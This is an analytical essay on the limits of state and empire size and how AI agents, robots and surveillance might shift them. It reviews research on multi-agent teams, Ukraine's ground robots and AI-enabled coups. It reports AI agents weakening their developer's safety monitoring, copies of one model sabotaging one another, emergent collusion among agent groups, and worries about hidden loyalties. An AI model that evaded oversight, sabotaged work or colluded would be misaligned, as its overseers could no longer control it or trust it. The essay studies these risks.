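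The more immediate constraint may be political. Wertheim argues in *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (2026) that American foreign policy has rested since the 1990s on an implicit bargain with voters that the United States would dominate an unthreatening world with little sacrifice on their part. Foreign-policy elites in both parties now see grave threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but voters still favour candidates who promise less war abroad, and defence spending has grown more slowly than the economy over the past decade.

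In 2024 a commission appointed by Congress recommended forces able to fight long wars in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. It called for defence spending at Cold War levels, which ranged from 5% to 17% of GDP, and admitted that this would require higher taxes and cuts to Social Security and Medicare. In today's economy, that range is about $1.6 trillion to about $5.5 trillion a year, and the upper figure is slightly more than all federal revenue in fiscal 2026.

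The country could probably afford the lower figure, since it spent more than 6% on average for much of the Cold War. Wertheim argues that voters are unlikely to accept such costs again because today's threats seem less pressing to them than communism did. More than two decades ago, Ferguson argued in *Understretch* that the United States had ample economic power but used too little of it for the aims it had set itself. Both describe a gap between what the country has promised to do and what its people will pay for. Such a gap can leave a hegemon unable to meet its commitments long before it runs out of resources.

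Wertheim expects American policy to remain unstable until the country either reduces its exposure to foreign threats or accepts higher costs. *A Grand Strategy of Consolidation* (2026) recommends something closer to the first course, modelled on Britain in Admiral Fisher's time, when he brought warships home from distant stations before the First World War. The 2027 defence request follows the second course. At about 4.7% of GDP, it is close to the bottom of the commission's range, but if Congress borrows to pay for it, voters will not have to accept the cost until later.

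## Whether AI agents would remove the cost of delegation

Governors who hid revenue or conquered provinces without orders often had aims their rulers did not share. If AI agents could do a governor's work without aims of their own, a state might lose less through delegation and do best at a larger size. The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar argument about firms in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) and then extended it to countries.

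### One AGI for a whole economy

Dai's argument has six steps:

1. Many industries have economies of scale, which encourage firms to grow.
2. Coordination costs among people grow faster than the number of people. At some point they outweigh the economies of scale, and the firm stops growing.
3. Most of these costs arise because people in the firm want different things. They hide information, put effort into impressing their superiors, and need managers and auditors to watch them.
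4. Suppose copies of an AGI replaced all the workers, and every copy was intent-aligned to the chief executive. The costs that come from differing aims would disappear.
5. The firm could then grow much larger. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.
6. Some governments would see this coming, nationalise their productive resources and put one AGI in charge of them. Their countries would outcompete those that refused.

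In the earlier example of a governor who could hide a good year, rewarding inspectors reduced the ruler's average revenue from 80 to 72. An aligned governor would report the good years, so the ruler would collect an average of 80.

The argument is weaker on how much larger the firm or country would become, because *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* gives no measurements of how fast coordination costs grow among people or among AIs. The sixth step is also about how a country organises its economy, not how much territory it holds. A richer country could afford more conquests but would still have to pay for each one.

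Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence*. The parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a rival would find no disgruntled employees to bribe or poach. Carl Shulman had discussed a version with software copies of human minds. An organisation of such copies faces a trade-off between skill and shared values, because giving each job to the mind that does it best produces a workforce with many values. Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialise and still share the same aims.

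### Aligned agents who know different things

In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the argument quite compelling if people can build human-level AGI and align it. But he pointed out that agents with the same aims can still have different information. When he worked in large companies, his aims did not conflict with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take too much time and effort even if every worker were aligned.

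Suppose a ruler wants to send spare grain to whichever of his 100 provinces has had the worst harvest. Aligned governors will report their harvests honestly, but someone still has to read and compare 100 reports. If each governor also needs to know every other province's harvest, the governors must send 9,900 reports in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* calls a failure to cooperate despite shared goals "miscoordination" and distinguishes it from conflict, where the goals differ.

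Dai replied that passing on information takes much less work than getting it out of people who have a reason to hide it. He also suggested a way to avoid most of that work, based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A firm with fully aligned managers could run each division like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordinating the divisions would clearly help. The merged firm should then do at least as well as the separate companies.

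Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the chief executive could no longer learn from seeing which companies fail. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah thought this might not work if a division had become a monopoly with nothing to replace it, but he guessed the effect was small. By the end he was more convinced that conflicting aims hurt firms more than their other coordination problems do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had said that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

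The idea of divisions applies better to mergers than to conquests. Two firms that merge and change nothing else are no worse off, but a state that conquers a province and leaves it to run itself still has to pay for the war and may gain little from owning the province.

Shah also doubted that less efficient countries would disappear unless someone defeated them in war. He expected antitrust laws to keep restraining companies, and worried more about governments that their people could no longer control. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets. He called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing himself.

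### What copies share and what they don't

Dai's argument assumes that agents already do what their leader wants, which developers can't yet guarantee. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so.

Copies of one model can also work against each other if their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put three copies of the same model to work on a single Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. The copies did not know about one another at first, and they ended up sabotaging one another's work.

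No copy had a career or a family to advance, so the conflict came entirely from the orders. A government could cause the same problem by accident, for example if its treasury told one agent to raise taxes in a province while its army told another to keep the province calm. It could prevent many such clashes by telling the agents about each other and saying whose orders come first. But someone at the centre would have to notice the contradiction, which is part of the coordination cost Shah had in mind.

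If the copies are alike, they will also tend to fail together. Suppose each of 100 governors has a 1% chance of rebelling in a given year. If the governors act independently, the ruler faces about one rebel a year and has 99 loyal governors to help put him down. If they are copies that react to the same trigger, there is a 99% chance in any year that nobody rebels and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average number of rebels is the same, but over 50 years the ruler has about a 40% chance of losing all his provinces at once.

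Copies also make poor inspectors of one another. If two inspectors each miss 10% of frauds for unrelated reasons, only 1% will get past both, but the figure stays at 10% if the inspectors are copies that miss the same frauds.

Using copies does help the ruler, because he can test one for years before he appoints it anywhere, and he can repair any flaw he finds in every copy. No emperor could do that with human governors. However, tests on a single agent may not show how a group will behave. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, by Öz (2026), describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and converged on one, although nobody had rewarded them for agreeing. That choice was harmless, but *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found more worrying behaviour, including conformity and something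 like collusion, in groups that had no instructions to behave that way. It concluded that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent this.

### Teams against single agents

Companies already run teams of AI agents, so researchers can measure some of these costs directly. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies theories of firm size to such teams and suggests comparing designs that differ by a single agent. This comparison applies the marginal rule to agents instead of provinces.

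Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 comparisons of single agents and teams of agents, using nine models and six kinds of task. They gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. Some teams had a lead agent, some debated as equals and some did both. In the rest, the members worked separately and the system simply joined their answers.

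| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate and almost cancel out on average (−0.3%). Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a lead agent could combine what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, whereas teams turned these steps into separate jobs and used much of their budget discussing them.

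Teams also tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this result held up best under statistical checks. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks, so the case for using a team on any given task should weaken.

Teams needed between 58% and 515% more turns of reasoning than a single agent. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

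T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, a team of 5 takes about 51 turns and a team of 10 about 157, so doubling the team roughly triples the number of turns. Dai had attributed overhead that grows faster than headcount to differences in people's values. The experiments found it among AI agents working on a shared task, but they tested at most nine agents, and the formula may not hold for much larger teams.

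Errors spread most when the agents worked separately. By one estimate of the extra work mistakes caused, errors were amplified 17.2 times in those teams and 4.4 times in teams with a lead agent that checked the work. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Other studies have found similar results when budgets were equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine of them and found that teams scored, on average, about 4 percentage points lower than single agents that could answer several times or use a similar budget. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among five separate answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The debating agents did better than a single attempt because they had more attempts, but debating made them less accurate than voting on separate answers.

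Debate can do harm because agents sometimes give up correct answers. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents who are wrong change to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right change to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves toward

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. A ruler with very good advisers may therefore do better by counting their votes than by letting them confer.

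*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also found no significant gain from using a team of agents instead of one when both had the same amount of computing. Even with two to three times as much, the team only matched the single agent.

These comparisons show whether it helps to divide a fixed budget among several agents. But a state that annexes a province can add agents and computing along with the territory, so its size depends on whether the extra agents bring in more than they cost.

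### When each agent has part of the answer

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents with exactly the same evidence gain no information by talking. Provincial governors, however, each know things about their own province that the others don't. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a situation much closer to that of the governors, and their study is also a good test of Shah's reply. They divided data among 2 to 100 copies of one model, let the copies send messages or share files, and asked every copy for the complete answer. The copies had no conflicting aims.

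With one model, the success rate of two agents was 15% to 49% lower than that of a single agent that had all the data. With 50 agents, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder levels of task. The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, did much better on simple jobs such as finding the largest number in the data, where it succeeded more than 40% of the time even with 100 agents. On jobs such as sorting all the data into one list, no team of 50 or more agents succeeded.

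The agents did exchange information. On the simple jobs, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partly correct answers but only 62% for fully correct ones, which suggests that the agents often had the information they needed but failed to combine it. This supports Shah, but the test demanded more than most government work does. A tax collector doesn't need to know the whole empire's accounts, and a ruler would be content with one office that could add them up.

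Better models should also reduce this cost. In another of Anthropic's experiments, each agent had private evidence for the right decision, while the evidence they all shared pointed to a wrong one. More capable models were better at bringing out evidence that only one agent had.

Some delay would remain even if every agent understood every message perfectly. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of a job can go on in parallel, s agents can speed it up by at most

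1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 90% of a job can be split among agents working in parallel, five agents can do it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can do it more than 10 times as fast. If only half the job can be split, the limit is twice as fast.

Researchers gave programming jobs to teams of up to five copies of a model. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the typical team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents divided the work themselves, the typical team was only 0.88 times as fast as one agent and failed 19 tests instead of 4. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the earlier steps were finished. They also sent many more messages, some of which contained only encouragement.

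One advantage of letting agents choose their own tasks was that they could take over from slower ones. The typical wait for the slowest agent was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds when the researchers fixed the assignments. Rulers face a similar choice between central orders, which prevent conflicts, and local discretion, which handles delays better.

Adding agents also eventually increases the resources each one uses. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. They treat eight as the most efficient size, but total token use rose throughout, so a single agent always used the fewest. Beyond eight, each agent had a smaller share of the application to build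 but used more tokens, presumably because it spent more of them on coordination.

Results are less regular on research tasks. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one to seven agents and found that larger teams usually did better, but that three sometimes beat five and five sometimes beat seven.

### Teams of hundreds and thousands

Much larger teams have since succeeded at projects that no small experiment could have predicted. Their early failures were mostly about organisation.

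Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. Changing the file system removed the queue, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Nobody had told them to protect their reputations, so timidity among officials may not have purely human causes.

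Cursor solved most of this by dividing the agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who completed them without talking to each other. The new team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. An extra layer of agents to check quality and settle conflicts slowed the work, and Cursor removed it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller project, in which Nicholas Carlini used 16 agents to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions. The project cost $20,000.

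The largest of these teams worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof in which a computer can check every step. It took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after they moved to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof.

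In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the proof with one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large and about 9 times as fast, so it used roughly twice as many agent-hours.

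The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. But it does show that 1,000 agents can work on one connected problem without coordination becoming unmanageable. A lead with 999 subordinates is also a far flatter organisation than Williamson's hierarchies, so orders pass through fewer levels.

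The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports results from Anthropic in which swarms of agents searching for security flaws found about as many per token as agents working alone. If output stays proportional to the tokens used as an organisation grows, coordination doesn't limit its size, but growth doesn't make it more efficient either.

### From software to provinces

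None of these studies compares AI teams with human teams of the same size on the same task. They show that AI agents have trouble coordinating, but Dai's argument depends on whether they have less trouble than people do. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best evidence that they can have less, since mathematicians had wanted a computer-checked version for years and had not finished one.

A computer could also check each piece of the proof, so the lead agent did not have to trust the helpers. Governments lack this advantage because no program can confirm that a tax assessment was fair or that a town is about to revolt. Programmers can restore an earlier version of a file after a mistake, but a governor can't undo a rebellion after provoking it. Officials also have to deal with people who hide their harvests, a problem that agents don't face when working on code.

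AI teams should handle some of a governor's work quite well. Collecting taxes in one province depends little on collecting them in another, so agents can divide the work as easily as they divide financial analysis. Moving an army through several provinces is closer to the Minecraft tasks, because each step depends on the one before. AI agents may therefore make routine administration easier to delegate long before they do the same for managing a war or a famine.

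The tests also lasted a few weeks at most, while governors served for years. Even in these short tests, Cursor had to restart its agents from time to time because they drifted from their task. A state could replace an AI governor every week if the notes it left for its successor were good enough, but nobody has tested this in governing a province.

Results from weaker models may soon be out of date, so the failures in *Silo-Bench* shouldn't count as permanent limits. But even perfect delegation would only bring the imaginary state back from two provinces to three, because the fourth would still lose money.

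### Who decides what the ruler reads

A ruler with thousands of AI officials would need other AI systems to sort and summarise their reports. Xuechen Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that a leader in this position can keep the formal right to decide while the power to govern passes to whatever handles the records. Niu draws on three cases from imperial China:

- **Qin:** The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest were too frightened to oppose him. Niu compares this with training an AI on human approval, which can teach it to agree with users who are wrong.
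- **Tang:** Emperors used court eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, much as a search system decides which documents an AI reads.
- **Ming:** The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule directly. There was too much paperwork for one man, so secretaries began attaching draft replies, and emperors usually approved them.

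Zhao Gao was disloyal, and an intent-aligned AI would not behave as he did. But the Tang and Ming problems can arise with loyal staff. Any ruler with more reports than he can read depends on whoever selects them and drafts for him, and he can't judge the selection by reading only the reports that were selected.

Niu's statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu argues that such governments deal with failures internally before the public notices. But they may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't show which explanation is right.

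A ruler can check some of his AI officials' work by having human auditors read original files at random. Suppose the officials make 10,000 decisions a day and a flaw affects 1% of them. Auditors who read 20 files a day have an 18% chance of finding an example on the first day and a 94% chance within two weeks. If the flaw affects one decision in 10,000, they will need 500 days on average to find an example. The auditors would have to choose the files themselves and know enough about the province to recognise a mistake.

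## Automated soldiers and workers

Loyal AI officials would let a ruler govern the same territory with less waste, but machines that could farm and fight would change how many workers and soldiers a state has. The tribe in Findlay's model has a fixed population, so every new soldier means one fewer farmer. A state that could build both workers and soldiers would be limited by its money for machines rather than by its population.

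### The conquest model with manufactured labour

The following extension of the model is an illustration and does not come from Findlay. Machines do all the work, and each can either farm or fight. Building and maintaining one costs w units of crop a year, and the state wants the largest crop it can get after paying for its machines. With the numbers from the earlier example (a = b = 0.5 and k = 40), the best share of machines in the army is still one third, and N machines produce a crop of

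Q = 3.92 × N^0.75.

Doubling the number of machines raises the crop by only 68%, because each extra soldier wins less land than the last. The state does best to keep building until one more machine adds exactly w to the crop, which gives

N = (2.94/w)^4.

| Yearly cost of a machine (w) | Machines | Territory | Crop | Crop left after paying for machines | Added by one more unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
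| 0.5 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 19,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 307,200 | 12,800 | 51,200 | 12,800 | 2 |

The state in the first row is the same size as the human tribe, with 400 soldiers and 800 workers. Each time the cost of machines halves, the state builds 16 times as many and holds four times as much territory, but it still stops expanding. Land also becomes more valuable because there are more machines to work it. In Findlay's model with a manufacturing sector, industry drew workers off the land and made conquest less attractive. Cheap machines that work the land would make conquest more attractive.

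How far the limit moves depends mostly on b, which measures how quickly territory grows with the army. Halving w multiplies the best territory by

2^(b/(a(1 − b))).

With a = 0.5, that is an increase of 41% if b is 0.2, a fourfold increase if b is 0.5 and a 256-fold increase if b is 0.8. If b is 1, territory grows in proportion to the army and the limit disappears. For example, if every soldier holds two units of land whatever the army's size, the state does best to put half its machines in the army, and each machine then adds about 0.71 to the crop. If a machine costs 0.5, each one makes a profit of 0.21, so the state keeps building them. If a machine costs 0.8, each one would make a loss, so the state builds none.

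Cheap labour therefore enlarges the state, but it removes the limit on its size only if larger armies don't suffer diminishing returns. Nobody has measured b for a real army. It could be close to 1 over some range, as Findlay's later version allows.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. With b at 0.5, an 18-fold fall in cost would multiply the best territory by 324. This result reflects the formula's sensitivity more than the prospects of any real state, because the formula assumes that each machine costs the same however many the state builds and that there is always more land to take.

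### Rulers who need nobody's consent

People can also refuse to work or fight. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their Forethought report that this has always spread power through society. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and he can't carry out an order that too many of them reject. If AI systems loyal to him could do all these jobs, he would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him into power.

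An army of machines would avoid the problem of people refusing to serve, which is serious even for a government defending its own country. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that roughly 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation (Livingstone 2026, *'We don't have infantry'*).

Forethought is concerned with coups, but the need for consent also affects how much territory a state can hold. Suppose a third of the cost of holding each imaginary province is extra pay and privileges that keep soldiers and officials loyal. Without those payments, the fourth province would cost about 43 instead of 65, slightly less than the 45 it yields, and the state would expand from three provinces to four. It would not take the fifth, which would cost about 57 and yield 30.

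A reduced need for the subjects' consent could matter more. In Alesina and colleagues' model, a ruler chooses a larger state when he must keep a smaller share of his subjects content. Automated police could reduce that share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so respond less to their citizens. A state that didn't need its citizens' work might have even less reason to listen to them.

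Cheap machines would also change what a conqueror wants. Findlay and O'Rourke's inclusive empire gains from the labour of the people it conquers. But when a machine costs 0.25, one more worker adds only 0.25 to the crop. A conquered farmer who needs 0.4 to live on would consume more than he added, so a ruler who cared only about output would want the land without its people.

Whether AI soldiers would obey one person depends on how developers and governments design them. Forethought doesn't expect them to be loyal to one person by default, because there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. It worries that leaders will push for personal loyalty anyway, that a crisis will rush the decision, and that nobody will have settled what a system should do when the head of state's orders conflict with the law. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI would need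 moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers so that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. These rules would preserve part of the old limit on rulers. But they would also make the army less useful to an ambitious ruler, so he would have a reason to remove them, and Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might succeed.

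### Carvalho on concentrated economic power

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and workers with machines would still depend on whoever supplied the machines. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how those suppliers could become very powerful. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, and it develops in four steps:

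1. Advanced AI remains expensive to develop, so a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, supply much of the world's cognitive labour.
2. Governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals. They exempt these companies from regulations, help to finance them, limit competition and protect their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to separate.
3. The companies buy up suppliers and customers, such as energy producers and firms that sell AI applications. They also raise prices for firms that can no longer manage without AI.
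4. Wages fall, and so does the income tax that governments collect on them. Governments come to rely on taxing the AI companies, which gain a say in what governments spend.

The price rises in the third step are an example of what economists call the hold-up problem. A firm that replaces wages of 100 with an AI service costing 40 saves 60 at first. Once its staff have left, rehiring might cost 20 in recruitment and training on top of the wages of 100. The AI supplier could then charge almost 120 and still be cheaper than rehiring.

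The same dependence could exist between countries. Carvalho thinks the companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a foreign country by cutting off its AI. A hegemon could then coerce countries it had never conquered, without having to supervise governors or pay garrisons. In terms of the marginal rule, the cost of gaining influence over one more country would be very low.

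This threat works only if the other country can't get AI elsewhere. Carvalho thought the alternative, in which AI is cheap to develop and run anywhere, had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-source reasoning model in January 2025. In late 2026 the best freely downloadable models were still only some months behind the leading ones. A country cut off by an American supplier could use one of these instead, although it would also need its own chips and electricity.

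Carvalho's other argument applies no matter who owns the AI. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and industrial employers needed healthy and educated workers, so both had a selfish reason to look after the people below them. He argues that European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because unrest threatened production. If machines did the work, elites would lose this selfish reason to look after people, and a country's power would no longer depend on the size and skill of its population.

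He may put too much weight on the elite's material interests. Voters in a democracy could tax the owners of machines before losing the power to do so, and he recommends competition policy and stronger democratic institutions for this purpose. The economic forecast is also uncertain. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations are most vulnerable to AI.

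### How far Ukraine has replaced its soldiers

Much of the current evidence on automated forces comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

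Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in one brigade with a battalion of ground robots, only 2% of the robots' tasks involve combat. Most of the rest involve carrying ammunition, food and wounded soldiers across ground that drones watch constantly. When a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, six robots failed to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive. A commander would be very unlikely to send seven human teams on the same journey.

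Small Wars Journal describes a combat robot, costing between $10,000 and $30,000, that held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. But robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as a team of soldiers can. In November 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the robots, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

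The machines also still need people. The head of one robotics company estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, and Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. Under that rule, a population of 1,200 could run at most 1,200 machines, however cheap they were. To run the 19,200 machines in the second row of the table, each person would have to supervise 16. The number of machines one person can supervise may therefore matter more to the size of a future army than the price of a robot. Engineers are already working on software that lets one person supervise several.

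Ground robots also need people to repair them. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people in their unmanned systems battalions because mud, mines and enemy fire wear the robots out quickly. In late 2025, a manufacturer said that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. At that rate, it would lose 730 to 1,825 a year, or 5 to 12% of the ground robots that Ukrainian units received in 2025.

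Enemy action can also make each machine more expensive to use. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) quotes a commander who says that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. If a robot costs $20,000, the loss per mission rises from about $1,500 to nearly $6,000. In the model, this raises w, which would shrink the optimal army even if the factory price stayed the same.

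When an army runs out of robots, soldiers have to do the work again. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. The figure is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff has separately counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

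The savings in lives are uncertain too. The Modern War Institute writes that robots have reduced Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%. According to Bidochko, that figure comes from a 2024 General Staff model estimating what systematic use of robots could achieve.

Ukraine's army is therefore far from the one that Forethought describes. It uses robots mainly because it has too few soldiers, and the robots let the remaining soldiers survive longer. But the number of missions more than tripled in eight months, so machines may soon be able to do more than evidence from 2026 suggests.

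So far, robots haven't clearly concentrated command either. Officers in the Third Army Corps told Bidochko that robots had cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out their orders. The software that makes this possible shows officers a live picture of the battle, but a ruler who trusted nobody could use the same picture to make those decisions himself.

A conqueror would find robots harder to use than Ukraine does, because Ukrainian units fight near their own workshops and factories. Bidochko notes that an army fighting abroad would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it. An army of machines would therefore still grow weaker the farther it fought from home.

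### Rivals and rebels with machines of their own

Cheap machines enlarge the state in the model because its neighbours don't get them. If the neighbours buy the same machines, each soldier wins less land. Suppose that, as w falls from 0.5 to 0.25, stronger neighbours reduce k from 40 to 20. The state then does best with 4,800 machines, of which 1,600 are soldiers. It needs an army four times as large to hold the same 800 units of land. The crop still doubles because there are also four times as many workers.

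Ukraine fits this case better than the case of a conqueror with a monopoly. A smaller country has used cheap machines to slow down a larger invader. If such machines help defenders more than attackers, automation could reduce the equilibrium size of an expanding state. Forethought also thinks it would be hard for a small group to seize a country if everyone had access to the best AI, because groups could keep one another in check. But it expects access to become more concentrated, since a company or government may keep its most powerful systems to itself for months or years.

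Rebels inside a conquered province would have more trouble getting machines than a neighbouring state would. They can download a model, but they also need somewhere to build and repair robots without the occupier finding it, and surveillance would make that harder.

### Surveillance as a holding cost

The evidence on surveillance comes from a government controlling its own population. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. They also found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

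This suggests that AI can already make a population cheaper to hold. In the earlier example of an occupation, 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants cost 2,000 per inhabitant, or 40% of local income. If a surveillance system cost 100 per inhabitant and let the occupier use only 10 soldiers per 1,000, the total would fall to 1,100, or 22% of income. The system would save money if it replaced more than one soldier in twenty.

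A foreign occupier might save much less than Chinese local governments did, because those governments already had police who spoke the language and courts that could punish people. Cameras can identify protesters, but soldiers, local police, or robots far more capable than the ones in Ukraine would still have to arrest them.

Surveillance may also turn people against the occupier. Railways gave European governments faster access to their minorities, but separatism increased anyway. Conquered people might resent constant surveillance by machines more than they resented a garrison, particularly if nobody corrected the machines' mistakes. If the occupier then needed 21 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants instead of 20, it would pay 2,200 per inhabitant, more than it paid before it installed the cameras. None of the Chinese evidence covers people who had recently lost a war to the government watching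 them.

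## Limits that do not depend on human agents

Even if a state had loyal AI officials, cheap machines and subjects who never rebelled, its orders would take time to arrive, its rivals might have equally good machines, and each new territory might be worth less to it than the last. These limits would apply to an expanding AI as well as to an emperor, though they might take effect at different distances.

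### Two weeks at the speed of light

The two-week travel limit that Marchetti and Ausubel proposed has weak support, but it is a convenient yardstick. They think Russia sold Alaska because it was far outside this limit, and later built the Trans-Siberian railway to bring Vladivostok within it.

If a government can rule any place its signals reach within two weeks, one government could rule all the planets in the solar system. Light takes only about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, the outermost planet. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, about 110 times as far as light travels in two weeks. *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013) points out that a question and its answer would take at least 8.5 years.

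Message speed alone makes an interplanetary empire seem easier to control than it would be, because soldiers or robots would travel much more slowly. With present rockets, they would take months to reach Mars.

### Delay in thinking time

Communication delays seem longer to a mind that thinks much faster than people do. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. A signal across the Earth takes about 0.1 seconds, which such a mind would experience as 17 minutes. A signal to Mars can take 22 minutes, or about 150 days of its thinking time. It would then wait ten months for a reply, twice as long as officials in Saint Petersburg waited to hear from the Amur in 1850.

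| Speed of thought | Clock time for two weeks of thinking | Distance light covers in that time | Furthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 days | 2,400 Earth–Sun distances | All the planets |
| 10,000 times faster | 2 minutes | 36 million km | The Moon, but not Mars |
| 1 million times faster | 1.2 seconds | 360,000 km | All of the Earth, but not quite the Moon |
| 1 billion times faster | 1.2 milliseconds | 360 km | London to Paris |

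The forum post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* concludes that faster minds make the world effectively larger. It compares a millionfold speed-up to the era before the telegraph, and describes global governments and even global markets as unlikely or impossible at a billionfold.

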